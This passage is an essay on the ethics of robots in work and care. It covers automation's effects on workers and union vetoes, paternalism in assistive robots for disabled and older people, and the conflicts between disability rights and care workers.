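Riek and Irani would probably answer, judging from their examples, that a robot does not have to work well to harm workers. The examples suggest that an employer can cut staff based on a sales pitch and leave the remaining workers to make up for the machine's failures. The prospect of a robot may also weaken workers in a pay negotiation, even if the robot never arrives. This answer is plausible, but an employer who cuts staff for a robot that fails will often have to hire people again, so the lasting job losses should come mainly from robots that work.

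Riek and Irani wrote that robots still faced "possibly insurmountable" problems, including a lack of good real-world data and poor safety and robustness, and that robot wrangling would always be necessary. But in December 2026, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* described a robot from the French startup Gobano that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. It can recognise and correct its own mistakes. It folds at only 68% of a human worker's rate, but in 18 hours it folds about as many towels as a person would in one and a half eight-hour shifts. A laundry could therefore replace people with this robot even though it is slower.

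Their doubts are better supported for general-purpose robots. DeGeurin also describes Neo, a home robot that attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely, which is fauxtomation. Humanoid robots are spreading, but from a small base. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* estimates that just over 38,000 were shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, with most of the recent growth in places like theme parks and shops. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) counts five million robots of all kinds in factories.

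Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) open *Responsible Humanoids*, their critique of the humanoid boom, with Riek and Irani's list of arguments. Moon is the roboticist who interviewed Riek about the 2014 code, and Ljungblad is also a co-author. They acknowledge remarkable progress in walking and a steep fall in prices, with one model selling for $16,000. But they found few real uses beyond handling bins, and the software was still largely at the prototype stage. Developers often move the same code from factories to eldercare without systematically checking that it suits the new setting. Lemaignan and colleagues also argue that replacing a care worker with a humanoid may ease a shortage while devaluing care as human work.

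### Slower development and a say for workers

Riek and Irani want researchers to slow the development of automation so that more people can shape it. They also want workers to have more control over whether and how it enters their workplace, including as part of a research project. They argue that designers should aim for good jobs and good results instead of productivity or profit.

A university lab can slow down its own work, but that will not stop a company like Gobano from selling to laundries. Delay also does harm if the robot would have prevented injuries. Worker control is the stronger proposal because it does not require every developer to agree to wait, and it would let workers accept the pallet-moving robot and refuse the one that takes the best job in the factory. But workers would already need some power to exercise this control. Most American workers have no union, so it is unclear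 who would exercise it in the region that Riek and Irani mainly write about.

Hyundai's workers in South Korea are unionised, and the company owns most of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, reported in June that 92% had voted to authorise a strike and were demanding a veto over robots in the company's factories. A strike followed, according to Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* (2026). Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, reads the union's position as closer to surrender, since it seemed to accept that the robots would come and wanted a deal to soften the effects. A veto could be used to block robots or to negotiate such a deal, because a union that can keep robots out can also demand large concessions for accepting them.

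It also matters who gets to vote. In a Japanese nursing home, the regular nurses might reasonably have rejected robots if they expected their wages to fall. Neither the non-regular carers the home would later hire nor the residents, who stood to gain from fewer restraints and pressure ulcers, would have had a vote. A disabled person who would rather rely on a machine than on a carer might object even more strongly to giving carers the final say.

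## Disabled people's control over assistive robots, 2024 to 2026

The person who wants a robot in the home is often a worried relative. In their 2024 workshop paper on paternalism, Ghosh and colleagues describe a woman they call María, who lives alone and has trouble with her memory, sight and balance after a recent stroke. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and fears she will have another stroke, but María refuses to have a nurse visit or to move into assisted living. So Matthew offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea and says she can look after herself.

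Ghosh and colleagues think that the robot's presence alone would be paternalistic if Matthew imposed it on his mother, María, and that each alert it sent him without her consent would be paternalistic too. They want mother and son to decide together. They ask what should happen if the two cannot agree, and whether María's clinician has a say, but leave both questions open.

### What makes a robot paternalistic

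Ghosh and colleagues define ableist paternalism as well-meant interference by people who wrongly treat a disability as reason enough to help, rescue or instruct someone. It includes giving unwanted help, treating adults like children, and dismissing their decisions because they supposedly don't know what they want. Robot-mediated paternalism occurs when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit the user, but the user doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it.

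A user may object to a robot's aim or only to its method. For example, someone may be glad to eat better but not want a robot to report every lapse. On their workshop poster, Ghosh and colleagues add the example of a robot that physically removes the unhealthy food. They use the term "robot-mediated" because a robot has no intentions of its own, so anyone judging its behaviour should also look at how people designed it.

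The idea for a robot can itself be paternalistic. Ghosh and colleagues borrow Ashley Shew's term "technoableism", the assumption that disability is a problem for technology to fix. They also borrow disability advocate Liz Jackson's term "disability dongle", a high-tech device that is meant for disabled people but does not meet their needs. Their example is the stair-climbing wheelchair. Their critique goes further than the 2014 code, which had no principle on whether a robot should exist.

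### Who decides for María

Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for ableist paternalism at three levels: unequal power among the people involved, the design process, and the robot's behaviour towards its user. María's case is a good test of this scheme, though they do not apply it to her case themselves.

Matthew probably has more power than his mother. He may be paying for the robot, and companies that sell monitoring robots have reason to please people like him. María can refuse, but if she relies on her son for other things, she may lose some of his goodwill. Ghosh and colleagues also include funding agencies among those involved. A funder may have decided years earlier, without María's involvement, that older people who live alone need monitoring.

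The design process runs from the first idea through development and deployment to the robot's removal. The most important decision along the way is what counts as a benefit to the user. A team that mainly interviews sons will probably build good alerts. If it interviewed women like María, it might build a robot that asks them before contacting anyone. Ghosh and colleagues warn that even a team that includes users can end up with ableist paternalism, depending on how it settles conflicts between users and everyone else.

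An engineer decides in advance how badly María must stumble in her kitchen before the robot sends Matthew an alert. Matthew may get the alert before she regains her balance. She can cancel it only if the engineer gave her a way to do so and enough time. The stakes are higher with a robotic wheelchair, which can physically override its user.

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues planned to turn these levels into a checklist of questions for designers rather than a set of universal rules, because decisions about health depend so much on circumstances. A checklist would make designers give reasons for their choices, and it would probably catch some careless ones. But designers would fill it in themselves, and even thoughtful answers would not give María the power to refuse.

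### Is Matthew's worry ableist?

Ghosh and colleagues reserve the term "ableist paternalism" for paternalism that someone justifies only by a disability. If Matthew installs the robot against his mother's wishes, he is being paternalistic, but not ableist by this definition, because he can point to a medical reason, the risk of a second stroke. He might worry just as much if she had recovered fully from the first.

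But almost anyone who overrules a disabled person can point to some risk, so the word "only" excuses too many people. Matthew's judgement of the risk may be ableist. He may overestimate it because María walks unsteadily, or assume that a person with a poor memory cannot weigh a danger for herself. He could ask whether he would accept the same risk for a parent without a disability. For example, the children of a 75-year-old who rides a motorcycle may complain about it without installing a monitor.

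María's memory matters if she forgets that she had a stroke, or what her doctor told her about having another. Someone would have to talk to her to find out, because the diagnosis alone does not show whether she has forgotten. Ghosh and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and accept that carers may sometimes have to overrule a person with dementia for safety.

Matthew also wants to stop worrying. Insofar as the robot is for his own peace of mind, it isn't paternalism, and he should ask for it as a favour. María might agree to message him every morning and still refuse a machine that watches her.

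The definition of robot-mediated paternalism has the opposite fault of covering too much. If a powered wheelchair slows down slightly before a kerb and its user has never heard of the feature, the definition, read literally, counts this as paternalism, though few users would mind. Ghosh and colleagues have a good reason to include benefits the user doesn't know about, since nobody can object to a nudge they haven't noticed. But they define paternalism in general as interference against a person's will, and the wheelchair does nothing its user would have refused.

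In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) suggest a better test for manipulation, which lets a robot influence people towards goals they already have as long as it does so openly and they know enough to say no. The wheelchair passes if the seller explains the feature and the user can switch it off. A robot that steers María towards bed at nine because its software has inferred that she needs more sleep fails if nobody told her it was doing this, even if she does need the sleep.

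Andriella and colleagues, who include Alyssa Kubota, are particularly concerned that in dementia care or rehabilitation, a robot may put needs its software has inferred above what the person has said. The resulting loss of autonomy is hard to detect because a robot that takes over tasks and saves effort tends to score well on efficiency and compliance. To detect it, researchers would have to measure whether people keep their skills and confidence over time. Andriella and colleagues rely mainly on earlier research and workshop debates, so they don't show how often this loss of autonomy happens.

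### Programming CARMEN

Riek's lab has also tried giving users more direct control. In the PODER study, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues invited seven people aged 62 to 91 to program CARMEN, the lab's tabletop robot. Six had mild cognitive impairment and one had just been diagnosed with dementia. Only one of the seven had worked in software development.

Participants could program the robot without typing code. They could draw a face for it on a large piece of paper, or write what it should say, and stick the paper onto the robot. They could also move its head and body by hand to show a gesture, or take Polaroid photos and arrange them like the frames of a stop-motion film. A researcher then helped them build the program from blocks on a screen, and they revised it after watching the robot run it. The robot's cameras and microphones stayed off.

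The researchers set three scenarios: doing well in a memory game, working with the robot for a week without the expected results, and having a stressful day. One man's programs used a jet taking off, fireworks and music from *Top Gun*. Another had the robot lead the breathing exercises he uses to relax. Most sessions ran well past the planned hour because participants wanted to try more.

All seven said PODER was easy to use, but their ratings on a standard usability questionnaire averaged 68 out of 100, a middling score. When a researcher told one man that he had programmed a robot that day, he replied, "I did?" Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues present his surprise as evidence that PODER required little mental effort, but it might also mean that the researcher had done most of the programming.

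Participants controlled what CARMEN said and did, but not its purpose. The researchers had chosen the robot. Two of the three scenarios came from earlier research and the third from a clinician. Participants could propose features that CARMEN lacked, but the hardware set limits. For example, one man wanted it to sway, which it couldn't do. All seven participants had taken part in an earlier study and knew that this one involved a robot, so they may have liked technology more than most people with their condition.

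Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues recommend demonstrating each step, programming in pairs and using a real robot, so people learn what it can do. Since researchers cannot stay indefinitely, they suggest training community health workers and placing the system in community centres. People with mild cognitive impairment might eventually run workshops for one another, which would give them the most control because they would no longer depend on the lab.

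Participants also wanted CARMEN to hold conversations and advise them on problems in their lives, features that robot ethicists warn against. Such a robot could mislead people about its abilities, and someone who can program a perfect companion may withdraw from other people. Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues admit that refusing to support these features could also be paternalistic. A lab that refuses because it can't make the advice reliable is not overruling anyone. But if it could build the feature and holds back because users might grow too attached, it is substituting its judgement for theirs, and it should at least let them argue for the feature.

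### Driving a robot with Long Covid

Having more control over a robot can also be tiring. People with Long Covid have symptoms that last more than three months after an infection, and slight exertion can make some of them ill for days or weeks. In *Envisioning Mobile Telemanipulator Robots for Long Covid*, Ghosh, Haripriyan and colleagues (2024) asked eight people with the condition about robots that would let them attend events remotely and handle objects there. Co-author Signe Redfield is from the Patient-Led Research Collaborative.

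The participants first watched two videos about Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a video link. During an online interview, they could drive it, talk to people through it and try handing over an object. They also suggested ways for it to adapt as their energy rose and fell.

All eight thought such a robot would be useful. One wanted to visit museums and watch their son play baseball. Another would use it to avoid catching Covid again and to save energy for things that can only be done in person.

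But participants expected other people to look down on them for using the robot. One imagined guests complaining that "Robot John" had come again and would knock over the donuts. The same person did not want the robot to look human, because people would laugh at it, and chronically ill people were tired of not being taken seriously. Participants also wanted to choose whether the robot revealed or concealed their disability.

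Ghosh and colleagues turned this into seven design considerations. For example, the robot should recover from errors with little work from its operator and follow some social etiquette. It should also allow for "crip time", the uneven pace at which many disabled people have to live. They recommend adjustable autonomy, so that the robot could find its own way down a corridor while the operator decides whom to talk to. An earlier robot, AV1, helped young people with chronic fatigue syndrome spend more time in school, but the effort of using it made some of them worse. The participants in PODER wanted more time to practise programming, whereas a person with Long Covid may want to hand over most of the driving and take it back on a better day.

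Eight interviews cannot show that the robot would save anyone's energy, particularly as the effects of exertion can last for weeks. An employer who provides a robot may also feel less need to improve the ventilation, which might leave a worker who would rather come in with no safe way to do so. Ghosh and colleagues partly address this in their last consideration, on infrastructure, where they ask designers to advocate for accessible spaces.

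### Disabled people for and against robots

At the DAWN café in Tokyo, people who have difficulty leaving home, including some with the muscle-wasting disease ALS, are paid to serve customers through remote-controlled robots. Rode, a disabled scholar of human-computer interaction, wrote about using a telepresence robot: "Scooters, wheelchairs and canes replaced by this other embodiment, I felt free." Her experience counts against the view that assistive robots are generally an insult to disabled people. But according to Ghosh and colleagues, she also found that the limitations of such a robot create a new form of disability, with its own stigma.

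Savage and Curran (2023) describe a project on disability and robotics that began with trepidation and questions about what robots could do in daily life. It moved towards disability identity and rights, and the question of who controls a robot's design, its purpose and the personal data it collects. Savage, a disabled academic in Bristol, later started a project on telepresence robots, when teaching had returned to campus but many disabled people were still shielding from Covid.

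Rua Williams is more sceptical. Gibson and Williams (2022), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe disabled people in the United States as surrounded, defined and partly controlled by technology and data, and find it less clear how far disabled people can use technology for their own goals. In a 2021 article, *I, Misfit*, Williams criticised the use of social robots in autism research as dehumanising. A robot that trains an autistic child to make eye contact may work exactly as intended and still mainly benefit adults who are uncomfortable when the child looks away. Letting the child program the robot's voice, as in PODER, would not meet this objection, which is to the robot's purpose. The objection is much weaker when applied to a telepresence robot that a disabled adult has asked for.

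Disability justice, a movement led by disabled people, links ableism to racism, poverty and other forms of oppression. Riek co-wrote the paper *Disability Justice in Human-Robot Interaction* for the 2026 HRI conference, and PODER had already drawn on some of the movement's principles. Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues connect one of these, "recognizing wholeness", to programs that reflected people's wider interests, such as the one based on *Top Gun*. It is good that a man with memory problems could make a robot he enjoyed, but this is a modest use of a framework that also addresses racism and poverty.

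Elavsky, in *Exploring the Tensions between Disability Justice and Human-Computer Interaction Research*, asks whether researchers in the field can ever honestly claim to do the work of disability justice. There are practical reasons for doubt. Researchers need publications and grants, and usually have to choose a project's topic before they recruit anyone. When the grant ends, they can move on to another subject, while the participants are still disabled and may not have a robot. A lab could reduce the imbalance by giving a disabled people's organisation control of part of the budget and the right to stop the project, though few universities would find that easy to accept. A lab that can't offer this might still do research that the movement finds useful, without describing it as disability justice.

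### When a robot replaces a carer

Someone who cannot lift a spoon may prefer a feeding robot to a care worker. They could eat at their own pace, and the robot would not get sick or talk during the meal. But if the robot works well, the care agency may cut the worker's hours. Riek and Irani want workers to have more control over automation, and Riek's papers on disability call for disabled people to have more control over assistive robots. In this case, the two groups may disagree about whether to use the robot.

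The conflict between disability rights and labor is older than care robots. Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor whom the 2026 disability justice paper cites, wrote about it in a 2016 essay, *Disability Rights and Labor: Is This Conflict Really Necessary?* Unions in the United States sometimes opposed closing state institutions for disabled people because their members worked there. Later, when the federal government extended overtime pay to most home care workers, some disability groups objected. They feared states would avoid the cost by limiting how many hours one assistant could work, which would force disabled people to let more strangers into their homes.

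Not every disabled person wants to do without carers. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers for *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* and note that assistive technology mostly pursues independence, although disabled people often value interdependence. A robot may also change a carer's job without ending it. *Relational autonomy with robots* (2026), a study of meal-assistance robots in a palliative care hospital, argues for looking at how the robot fits into a patient's whole care network instead of only at the patient and the machine. The Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots had more staff, though on less secure contracts. But an institution that needs more staff may respond to robots differently from a government trying to cut spending on home care.

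When a disabled person's choice of who or what feeds them conflicts with a care worker's need for wages, the disabled person should decide. It is their body and their meal, and the worker's need for wages does not give the worker a right to feed them. The worker does have a claim on whoever funds the care, for other hours, retraining or compensation. It would be unfair to make the disabled person meet that claim by accepting help they don't want.

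The funder's interests can differ from those of both the disabled person and the carer. If one person happily gives up ten hours of help a week for a feeding robot, the funder may offer the next person the robot and ten fewer hours, whether or not they want that trade. Disabled people and carers therefore both have reason to demand that nobody lose human help for refusing a robot. María should have the same protection if she changes her mind about the nurse and finds that her insurer will pay only for the robot. Such a rule would reduce the savings that attract funders to these robots, so fewer might be built.
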